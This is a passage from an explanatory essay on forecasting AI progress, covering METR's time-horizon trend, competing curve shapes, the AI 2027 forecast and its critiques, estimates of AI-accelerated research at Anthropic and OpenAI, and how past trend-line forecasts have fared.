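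"Superexponential" also has a looser meaning that is easy to misuse. In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2025) looks for a positive third derivative, meaning that the acceleration is increasing. Any ordinary exponential with a constant doubling time meets that criterion, as Orban partly recognises when he notes that a positive third derivative isn't sufficient for shrinking doubling times. Growth is superexponential only if the growth rate divided by the current level rises over time, whereas for an exponential this ratio is constant. Orban also tests his detection method only on simulated data.

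### The forecast behind AI 2027

The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Its timelines supplement extended METR's trend and gave substantial weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Because the supplement modelled AI's effect on research speed separately, it had to justify the shrinking doubling times in another way. One argument was that going from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one day to two.

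*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the physicist and blogger titotal, argues that this curve was poorly justified and fitted METR's earlier data badly. It also shows that the forecast depended surprisingly little on how capable current models were.

Suppose the target is 20 doublings away. If every doubling takes four months, reaching it takes 80 months, and starting ten doublings further back adds 40. If the first doubling takes four months from either starting point but each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, the formula above gives 35 and 38 months. A model with a one-minute horizon would then be only about three months behind a model with a 16-hour horizon. That is hard to believe, and it follows from fixing the first doubling time without regard to the starting level.

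Eli Lifland, one of the forecast's authors, accepted some of titotal's criticisms, and the team revised the model, but he continued to defend a superexponential curve. An AI system that can do any task a person can, however long, has an infinite time horizon, so a trend that reaches such a system on a definite date must eventually grow faster than any exponential. This is a reason to expect the curve to steepen eventually, provided such a system is possible, but it doesn't establish when the steepening starts or whether 10% is the right number. The argument also applies more to time horizons than to capability, since the ECI could rise in a straight line while the horizon, measured in hours, went to infinity.

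### How much faster researchers work

The largest claimed gains from AI-assisted research are people's own estimates. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. These estimates came from informal Slack polls, and METR treated them as very weak evidence.

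A smaller claim, that Mythos had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, has also drawn doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain would make AI assistance as valuable to the company as having its technical staff work four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

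Counts of code don't rely on self-reports, but they have to be converted into research output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this implies coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output under every standard economic model he tried. For example, if output rose only with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code would double output. Kwa assumes that the code is as good as before and no wordier, which is doubtful for code written by agents, and he notes that others at METR disagree with him.

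OpenAI asked its researchers a more useful question: what would they give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months? The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. A team of ten that would give up four people to keep its agents values each person with agents at about 1.7 people without them. These answers are still opinions, but the researchers had to compare agents with something whose value they know, and the result is far below 12.

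OpenAI's data also show why large gains on some tasks may not carry over to research as a whole. Its agents did 79% of the work of monitoring training runs unaided, but only 35% of the work of launching them and 25% of the work of writing code for the systems that run finished models. As agents take over some tasks, the ones that still need people take up a growing share of the time.

METR has tried to measure research output directly, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours and costs roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs to improve on an already highly optimised record. GPT-5.5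 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise.

On that task, an agent spending its whole budget would have been worse value for money than a person. But METR started the agents from a program that people had already spent years improving, and stronger models have come out since. The test also measures what agents achieve alone, whereas most of the reported speed-up comes from people working with them.

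### Anthropic's threshold and METR's estimate

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026, includes a formal test for when this kind of acceleration becomes dangerous. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the test's two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The second is that the acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

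In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to 80,000 Hours, METR later calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

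METR based its main assessment on eleven weeks of work at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's index, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

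METR estimates that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If this is a simple share of a doubling, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than twice as fast. METR is confident that compute growth did not speed up, so the logarithmic formula implies that everything other than compute improved roughly three times as fast. That is a much bigger claim than "twice as fast" suggests, so it matters more whether the index's slope really increased that much.

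METR also warned that the result might hold only for well-specified tasks that software can grade, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026). In a reply quoted in the same article, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the company's redactions, saying that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk giving other developers a roadmap.

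In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and 80,000 Hours reports that a filing days later said it had done so. The filing based this partly on what the company expects from its next models, which the test allows. The chart alone could not have shown whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends well to either side of two.

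### What feedback would look like on a chart

If AI-assisted research speeds up AI progress, the growth rate should keep rising as models improve. A single shift to a steeper straight line is weaker evidence of this feedback, because many one-off causes can produce it. The trend in Anthropic's scores steepens in October 2025, and one year of data after that is too little to show whether the new segment is curving upwards.

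One such cause is a larger model. Toby Ord pointed out that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a single jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he found, leaves progress only about 1.4 times as fast. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the data well. Both versions still show some acceleration. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. He may be right, but readers would have to trust evidence they haven't seen.

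Another explanation is that Anthropic got its boost from reasoning training later than OpenAI did. In a comment on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, whereas if AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the frontier should now be rising about four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't. Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, months before its scores began rising faster, so this explanation requires that its large-scale reasoning training came later. The explanation fits the public data well, including the small change in the overall frontier's slope after September 2025.

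Growth in spending on agents could also produce a temporary acceleration. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent computing a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. If that monthly growth continued for another year, the figure would reach nearly $800,000 a day. Companies can increase this spending quickly only while it is small compared with their other costs, so any part of the research speed-up that depends on this growth should fade, much as the gains from shifting compute into reinforcement learning were expected to.

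An analyst needs data on the inputs as well as the scores to separate feedback from these causes. Feedback should produce faster gains in algorithmic efficiency at a given level of compute and staff, first at the companies and in the kinds of research that use AI most. There should also be a delay between a model's internal release and the arrival of the models it helped to build. METR saw much of this information at Anthropic, but others outside the company have not.

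A straight line doesn't rule out feedback from AI-assisted research either. If compute growth fell from fivefold to twofold a year while AI assistance doubled the speed of efficiency research, the slope would rise by only 7%. That change would be too small to notice on any current chart, even though AI assistance would now be responsible for a large part of the trend.

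## Why curves that fit the past equally well give different forecasts

Two series start at 1 and at first double every period. One keeps doubling forever, and the other follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000.

| Periods | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 5.1 |

After five periods the two series have reached 32 and 31, a difference of 3%. METR's 95% intervals often extend a factor of two or more on either side of the estimate. With errors that large, an analyst would have to average more than 500 independent measurements to tell 31 from 32. The series differ by a factor of two only after ten periods, when the second is already at half its ceiling.

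A real forecaster has a harder task, because the growth rate is unknown too. A plain exponential that grows 1.99-fold per period instead of doubling stays within 1% of the first six points of the series with the ceiling. The height of the ceiling also has little effect on the early values. Ceilings of 500, 1,000 and 10,000 give values of 30, 31 and 32 after five periods, but about 490, 970 and 7,700 after fifteen.

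A logistic curve's ceiling isn't identifiable from early data, meaning the data can't determine its value, because the curve is still close to the exponential it started on. It falls below that exponential by roughly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. If METR's time horizon had a ceiling of 120 hours, a model at 12 hours would be only about 10% below the exponential. A ceiling fitted at that stage comes from noise in the last few points or from the choice of formula. Ge and colleagues' logistic curve, for example, implied a ceiling of about three and a half hours, which later models passed.

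Gentle bends are just as hard to detect. Suppose frontier models came out evenly over the 33 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and the trend line for their time horizons doubles every 131 days and ends at six hours. Bending the line upwards, so that it is a third of a doubling higher at both ends and a sixth of a doubling lower in the middle, changes it by at most 26% over that period. The straight line reaches a one-month horizon (167 hours) around the end of August 2027, while the bent line reaches it in February 2027. If the line bends downwards by the same amount, it peaks at about 77 hours in late 2029 and never reaches one month.

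### Four shapes for METR's data

A Bayesian reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026 made this comparison with METR's actual results on TH1.1, up to GPT-5.2. METR first estimates each model's horizon and then draws a line through the estimates. The reanalysis did both at once, so that uncertainty about each model's ability carried through to the trend:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

b = c + k log t + task variation

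θ = f(date) + model variation

θ is a model's ability, and b and a are a task's difficulty and discrimination. Difficulty depends on the human time t, but two tasks of the same length can differ. Likewise, two models released on the same day can differ in ability. METR's formula has neither kind of variation, and it gives each AI model its own slope where this one gives each task its own. The analyst tried four shapes for f.

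| Shape of f | What happens to the time horizon |
|---|---|
| Linear | doubles at a constant pace |
| Quadratic | doubles faster and faster if the curve bends upwards |
| Power law | can speed up or slow down; sped up when fitted to these data |
| Saturating | levels off |

The analyst compared the four fits by estimating the probability each curve would assign to a result left out of the fitting, then adding up the logarithms of these probabilities over all the results. The totals differed by at most about six points. The Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), was 0.067 for all four. Yet the saturating curve almost never reached a one-month horizon, while the other three eventually reach any horizon, on dates that depend heavily on the curve's shape.

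Read literally, six points on a logarithmic scale means odds of about 400 to 1, but the total covers thousands of results, and chance can easily move it by that much. The score is also a poor test of the trend. Each unseen result is usually one model's outcome on one task, so the fit still includes that model's outcomes on all the other tasks. Those outcomes determine the model's estimated ability almost regardless of f. To test f, an analyst would have to leave out the newest models entirely.

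The data barely distinguish the shapes, so the forecasts depend on the priors, the ranges of values the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. AI coding assistants picked this study's priors, which the analyst thought looked reasonable. That is weak justification, especially for the saturating curve's ceiling. If the prior had allowed higher ceilings, many more of the saturating curves would probably have reached one month.

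### Tasks of the same length that differ in difficulty

The reanalysis also estimated how much tasks that take people the same time vary in difficulty for AI. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations the factor is about 23, so an unusually hard ten-minute task can be as difficult as an average task that takes people nearly four hours.

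This variation matters most for the 80% horizon, which can be calculated for a task of average difficulty for its length or for a task picked at random. The horizon for a random task is shorter because very hard tasks lower the success rate more than very easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis gave 21 minutes for an average task and 0.8 minutes for a random one. METR's published figure was 15 minutes.

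The analyst first thought METR's method was closer to the average-task version, but accepted a correction from METR's Thomas Kwa. Kwa said the method is closer to the random-task version because METR reads the 80% point off a curve fitted to all tasks, including unusually hard ones.

A statistician who works with METR had built a separate Bayesian model, also for random tasks. Its 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's, rather than far shorter. He suspected the difference came from tasks that no human had been timed on. Errors in the estimated lengths of those tasks look like differences in difficulty, so the factor of 4.7 is probably too high. He recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimate and a human timing, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

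Changing the definition of the horizon shifts forecast dates surprisingly little. For a horizon of 125 years at 80% success, a level used in the AI Futures Project's forecasts, an equal mix of the quadratic and the power law gave a mean date of June 2030 for average tasks and April 2031 for random ones, a gap of ten months. With the straight line, the gap was about 20 months. A 26-fold difference in horizon, like the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is 4.7 doublings, which take about 19 months at four months each. The gap is smaller for curves that steepen because they get through those doublings faster.

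### What the older models added

Kwa also pointed out that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019. He expected the straight line and a slightly steepening power law to fit the whole period best. The analyst joined the old and new series and refitted all four curves. The curves' scores then differed by at most about three points, so seven years of data didn't distinguish them any better than three years had.

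The longer series has a visible kink around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in 2024, which a single smooth curve fits poorly. The analyst did not try a line with a break, because each fit took a long time to run.

Leaving out the bent line affects the forecast. Suppose horizons doubled 1.7 times a year around 2021 and three times a year around 2025. A bent line keeps the rate at three doublings a year from then on. A quadratic treats even a single past break as steady acceleration, so the rate keeps rising by 1.3 doublings a year every four years. By 2029 it reaches 4.3 doublings a year, or one every 2.8 months.

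The flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes could have the same effect. The best models crossed most of it in 2024, and a smooth curve fitted to horizons in minutes could project that quick passage forward as lasting acceleration.

### How much the slope alone matters

Forecasters who agree on a straight line still have to choose its slope. Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so reaching 167 hours would take another 3.8 doublings. The forecast date depends on the doubling time, and METR's estimate of that changes with where the data start.

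| Doubling time | Source | One month, starting from 12 hours in February 2026 | One month, starting from 40 hours in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | TH1.1, models since 2024 | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | March 2027 | April 2027 |
| 131 days | TH1.1, models since 2023 | June 2027 | May 2027 |
| 196 days | joined series since 2019 | February 2028 | October 2027 |

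The last column uses newer figures. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's account of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, which found that models including GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours and we start from Astra's release in September, a horizon of one month is 2.1 doublings away.

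The choice of slope matters less when fewer doublings are left, so the dates span 13 months in the first forecast but only seven in the second. The starting point now matters about as much as the slope. With a 3.6-month doubling time, the forecast date is August 2027 if Astra's true horizon is 20 hours and the end of December 2026 if it is 80 hours. An error of that size is plausible because "about a working week" is a rounded, second-hand figure.

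The February figure of 12 hours comes from TH1.1 and the September figure of 40 hours comes from TH2, so the change of suite could account for part of the rise. Combining the columns would therefore be a mistake, even though the 121-day doubling time it implies appears to confirm the recent trend.

Most of the technical corrections to METR's method matter much less than the choice of starting year. ErnestScribbler found changes of less than 10% in the doubling time, which would shift the 131-day forecast by at most about 50 days.

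### How errors grow with distance

Evidence from other technologies shows how quickly trend-line forecasts go wrong. Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) tested a simple forecasting rule on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, industrial chemicals and Japanese beer. For each possible past date, it made a forecast from the data available then and compared it with what happened. The test produced more than 6,000 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead.

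An ordinary regression assumes that each year's deviation from the line is temporary. Farmer and Lafond assumed instead that costs follow a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is that year's random shock. A good or bad year shifts every later value, so shocks accumulate. The forecast starts from the latest data point, not from a fitted line, and continues at the average past rate. For a forecast τ years ahead based on m yearly changes, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated yearly noise squared, is:

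(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The first τ comes from future shocks. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated slope, whose effect grows in proportion to the forecast distance. This term becomes the larger one once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back. The fraction in front accounts for the noise level also being an estimate. The table gives the square root of the formula, which is a typical forecast error in multiples of one year's noise.

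| Years ahead | 7 yearly changes in the data | 16 yearly changes in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 4.3 |

METR's series had about seven yearly changes by early 2026. If its yearly noise is one doubling, a five-year forecast would typically miss by 3.6 doublings, or a factor of 12. Using only the data since GPT-4 would leave three yearly changes, and the formula divides by zero when m = 3.

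Yearly noise of one doubling may be too low an estimate. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies were also noisier. At 131 days per doubling, the time horizon grows more than twice as fast as DNA sequencing costs fell, the fastest improvement in their data. Extending their two fitted relations that far gives yearly noise of 1.2 or 2.1 doublings. That is a long extrapolation, and it assumes that minutes of human work behave like prices.

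The errors in the historical test were larger than the formula predicts. Shocks in neighbouring years tended to go in the same direction, and the squared errors were about twice as large as they would be with independent shocks. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast, though few of the series were long enough to test this.

Still, Farmer and Lafond concluded that breaks in trend were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Their forecasts also improved as they used more history, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested in detail. That is a reason not to discard the data from before 2024 just because the latest slope is steeper. However, they had removed 13 technologies that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. So their results apply to trends that already exist, a condition that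 METR's chart at least meets.

Starting a forecast from the latest data point is riskier for AI than for most of the technologies studied. If METR's estimate of the newest model's time horizon is twice the true value, every forecast that starts there begins twice as high as it should. The same error has less effect on a regression line, which is fitted to all the models.

### Weighting the curves

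A forecaster can give each curve a weight and combine their predictions instead of choosing one. The weights should depend on how plausible each curve seemed beforehand (the prior) and how well it has predicted since. When the data barely distinguish between the curves, the weights stay close to the prior, so readers need to know what it was. The Bayesian reanalysis stated its prior openly, as an equal mix of quadratic and power law for a reader who already believed in acceleration.

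Readers can sometimes infer a forecaster's prior from a published forecast. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Extending a five-hour horizon to the end of the year at METR's three doubling times gives about 20 hours on the long-run trend, 40 on the trend since 2023 and 110 on the fastest trend. Her median was therefore a little above the long-run trend, and she gave only a 20% chance to anything faster than the trend since 2023.

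A forecaster may also expect the slope to change. The post *METR Time Horizons*, for example, predicted slower growth from 2026 or 2027. If a model's time horizon starts at 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every 89 days, it reaches one month (167 working hours) in January 2027. Changing the doubling time to 196 days at the end of 2026 delays that by less than two weeks, but it delays a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, from November 2027 to December 2028.

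Combining the curves as probabilities is safer than averaging their values. Three years of growth multiplies the horizon by about 5,100 at 89 days per doubling, 330 at 131 days and 48 at 196 days. The average of the three is about 1,800, nearly all of it from the fastest curve, while the median is 330. Farmer and Lafond forecast the median cost for a related reason, which is that uncertainty about the slope makes the mean grow without limit as the forecast extends further ahead.

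Averaging dates causes a similar problem. If one curve with a 10% weight levels off below a one-month horizon, it never reaches that horizon, so the average date for reaching it is undefined. A forecaster can still give a probability of reaching it by the end of 2027, such as 85%. Farmer and Lafond forecast solar panel prices this way, giving a probability of roughly 5% that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013, even though prices had fallen by about 10% a year.

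Results from new models then test the curves on data they were not fitted to. Each curve gives a probability distribution for the next result in advance, and the forecaster multiplies the curve's weight by the probability it gave to the actual result. Suppose a measurement's 95% interval extends a factor of two either way, and two curves start with equal weight. If their predictions are one doubling apart and the result matches one of them exactly, that curve's weight rises to 88%. If they are a quarter of a doubling apart, it rises only to 53%, and the forecaster would need about 24 such results to reach odds of 20 to 1. Errors shared by all models on one task suite would raise that number.

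The curves diverge most for the newest models, which METR can measure least well. METR (2026) warned in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models solved more of the suite. Lee reports that METR's staff also warned on Twitter against treating the latest results as exact, and that David Rein stressed how noisy they were. A forecaster who ignores this uncertainty will change the weights too quickly after one surprising result.

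### Why a straight line can still be the better forecast

A flexible curve can follow the true trend more closely, but it also follows the noise. Suppose we fit a straight line and a quadratic to 15 frontier models spread evenly over 33 months, each with a typical measurement error of half a doubling. In a forecast 16.5 months past the last model, noise alone causes a typical error of 0.4 doublings for the straight line and 1.4 for the quadratic. At 33 months past the last model, the errors are 0.6 and 3.3.

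The line has additional error if the true trend bends. With the upward bend from the example above, a third of a doubling at each end, the line's typical error at 16.5 months rises to 1.9 doublings, so the quadratic forecasts better. With half that bend, the line's typical error is 1.0 doublings, and it forecasts better than the quadratic even though the quadratic has the right shape.

Farmer and Lafond had too little data on each technology to estimate how strongly its shocks carried over from year to year, so they used one value for all 53. They expected the true value to vary between technologies, but thought separate estimates would be so noisy that the forecasts would get worse.

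This is an argument for a straight line as the central forecast, but it gets weaker as data accumulate. In Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves, steeper lines for reasoning models predicted best on three of the four measures. The argument also doesn't support the narrow interval that usually comes with a fitted line, because that interval assumes the line has the right shape. The range around the forecast should be based on how far past forecasts missed and on the other curves that still fit.

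## How forecasts from AI trend lines have turned out

The best way to judge a trend line is to compare it with later results. METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, and enough models have come out since then to check it. Several forecasters have also published predictions for specific dates based on the same chart. Many of these predictions were too low. Others, especially the *AI 2027* scenario, predicted much faster progress than at first occurred.

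### One year of METR's line

When METR drew its line, the newest frontier model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, with a horizon of 60 minutes on TH1.1. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, on 5 February 2026. Extending the trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a forecast of 60 minutes × 2^(346/d) for that date, where d is the doubling time in days.

| Doubling time | Source of the rate | Forecast for February 2026 |
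|---|---|---|
| 212 days (seven months) | METR's paper, March 2025 | 3.1 hours |
| 131 days | TH1.1, models since 2023 | 6.2 hours |
| about four months | the frontier from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o3 | 7.2 hours |
| 89 days | TH1.1, models since 2024 | 14.8 hours |

METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. The seven-month line's forecast of about three hours was too low by a factor of nearly four, and the line would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027. METR's interval for the model, 5 to 66 hours, excludes that forecast but includes all the others in the table.

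The 89-day rate came closest, but nobody could have used it in February 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the 131-day and 89-day rates a week before Opus 4.6 came out, and METR had calculated both partly from models released during the year being forecast. The four-month rate is a fairer test because it needs no data from after April 2025, but its forecast was still about 40% too low.

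METR also corrected its fitting software in March 2026, after the January measurement of 60 minutes and before the later one of 12 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent values by up to 20%, so without it Opus 4.6 would be at 15 hours at most. At 15 hours, the doubling time implied by the two models would be 89 days instead of 97, a small difference compared with the width of the interval.

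The recent slope can also change a lot within a few months. Around the end of 2025, commenters on LessWrong noticed that growth from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had slowed back to roughly one doubling every seven months. One calculated that the horizon would reach eight hours in September 2026 if that rate continued. The interval for METR's estimate of Claude Mythos Preview, published in May 2026, had a lower end of 8.5 hours. Extrapolating the latest slope would have given a better forecast in April 2025 than in December 2025.

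### A forecast for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra of METR made her forecast on 14 January 2026 and abandoned it within weeks. She explains both decisions in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). The long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra couldn't tell whether the faster recent growth was a new trend, so she started from the long-run trend and raised her median slightly, to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

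Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, since it was so noisy, but she also looked at the individual tasks. METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks that were estimated to take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Outside the suite, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, and had ported a large game. The results were imperfect, but each job would have taken a person weeks or months. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress at that pace. Her new guess was over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

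Cotra also had a reason to expect the horizon to grow faster. Most month-long software projects can be usefully divided among several people, unlike an hour of debugging. An agent that consistently handles 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on a project of any size by handing pieces to other agents. Cotra doubts this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. One of her colleagues proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to finish it. If he is right, the horizon as usually measured, in one person's working time, should start to grow superexponentially at about the task lengths that models were then reaching.

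By November, Cotra's January forecast looked better than she had feared. Her median was too low, but her range held up reasonably well. The second-hand figure for GPT-6 Astra, from the update by Kinniment and colleagues, is "a working week". If that means 40 hours, it equals her original 80th percentile, which outcomes should reach about one time in five.

The revised guess may turn out too high. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from Astra's release in September, it would reach about 85 hours at the end of December. That is close enough to 100 that whether the guess is right could depend on how "a working week" is rounded. The newer tasks in TH2 may also differ from the ones she had in mind.

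### Predicting one model's horizon from its other scores

Anthropic and OpenAI released Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex almost simultaneously in February 2026. Soon after, a forecaster on the Effective Altruism Forum tried to predict the models' time horizons before METR published its measurements. The forecaster polled their Twitter followers, whose predictions averaged 7.9 hours for Opus and 8.7 hours for Codex.

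The forecaster's own method was to refit the ECI's formula with four more benchmarks, then use a regression to relate the logarithm of METR's horizon to the resulting capability scores. The regression used eight models released after o3 and gave more weight to the stronger ones. The fitted line passed close to GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, but this didn't test its predictions because both models were among the eight used to fit it.

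The method's estimate for Codex agreed with the poll. Its estimate for Opus was far higher than the poll's, largely because of one excellent score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that came out as the hardest benchmark in the fit. The forecaster suspected that both companies had published the results that made their models look good. The two models had only one benchmark in common, Terminal-Bench 2.0, on which Codex scored 65% and Opus 63%. The forecaster's final personal guess was about 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

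Shortly afterwards, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, including a very high one on ARC-AGI-2. When the forecaster added these scores to the fit, the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 fell and that of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, rose. This moved Codex slightly ahead of Opus, though neither model had changed. Gemini went ahead of both, with an estimate of 11 hours.

METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus is about half a doubling above the forecaster's guess and slightly further above the poll's average. Both predictions are well inside METR's interval, so this one result can't show whether the regression predicts better than the Twitter followers. But it shows how fragile such a conversion is when a new model has few published scores.

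### Panels and other tests

Forecasting panels have missed by much more. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned predictions for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems on which the best model scored 6.9%. The forecasters' median prediction for June 2022 was 12.7%, and they expected a score above 50% by 2025. The best score in June 2022 was 50.3%. Even when measured in logits, which adjust for the S-shaped curve that percentage scores tend to follow, the gain was about four times what they had predicted.

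A recent forecast for models that must answer without writing out any reasoning first was also too low. The Think Fast project estimated time horizons for this setting from models released between 2019 and April 2026. Its median forecast was that the horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. Even 8 minutes is above the 2028 forecast. The size of the miss is uncertain because Astra nearly saturates the tasks, though AISI got a similar figure, 30 minutes, on mathematics alone.

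Respondents to the AI 2025 survey were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. They expected a best score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 81%. Faulty problems in the test may explain part of the miss, since they may have imposed a ceiling of about 84% on any model that hadn't seen the answers. Revenue has no such ceiling, and the same respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

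### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* assumed that horizons would grow superexponentially and made numerical predictions for 2025. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It scored each measure by its pace, where 1 means progress as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025 and reached $500 billion in October. The scenario had predicted $500 billion by June, so two months of predicted growth took six, a pace of about a third.

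The project's overall grade was roughly 0.65. Seven of its 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, where events were mostly on schedule, so the grade was averaged by category to keep computing power from dominating. A plain average of the predictions gives 0.75 and their median is 0.84. A note from July 2026 raised the overall grade to about 0.75.

In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year against a forecast of $18 billion.

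The accuracy of the *AI 2027* forecast for METR's 80% time horizon depends on which of two lines is used. In August 2025, tdo posted METR's results for GPT-5, including an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A reader replied that the superexponential line on the *AI 2027* graph rose to four hours by the end of the year, which looked out of reach. The AI Futures Project later acknowledged an error in the graph it had shared. Horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the underlying model. Naam reads METR's chart as showing four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, a few months later than the faulty line predicted.

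Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the scenario's authors, warned at launch that events in the scenario moved faster than most of the team expected, and suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. A pace of 0.65 is therefore less of a miss than it would be for a central forecast.

The authors also used the grade to make a new forecast. In the scenario, AI progresses from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 moves this period to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, and accounting for that moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

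Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The measure closest to the scenario's central claim was how much AI speeds up AI research, and the authors' own estimate of this was only 17% of the prediction. By November, they judged events to be ahead on that measure.

### The revision of November 2026

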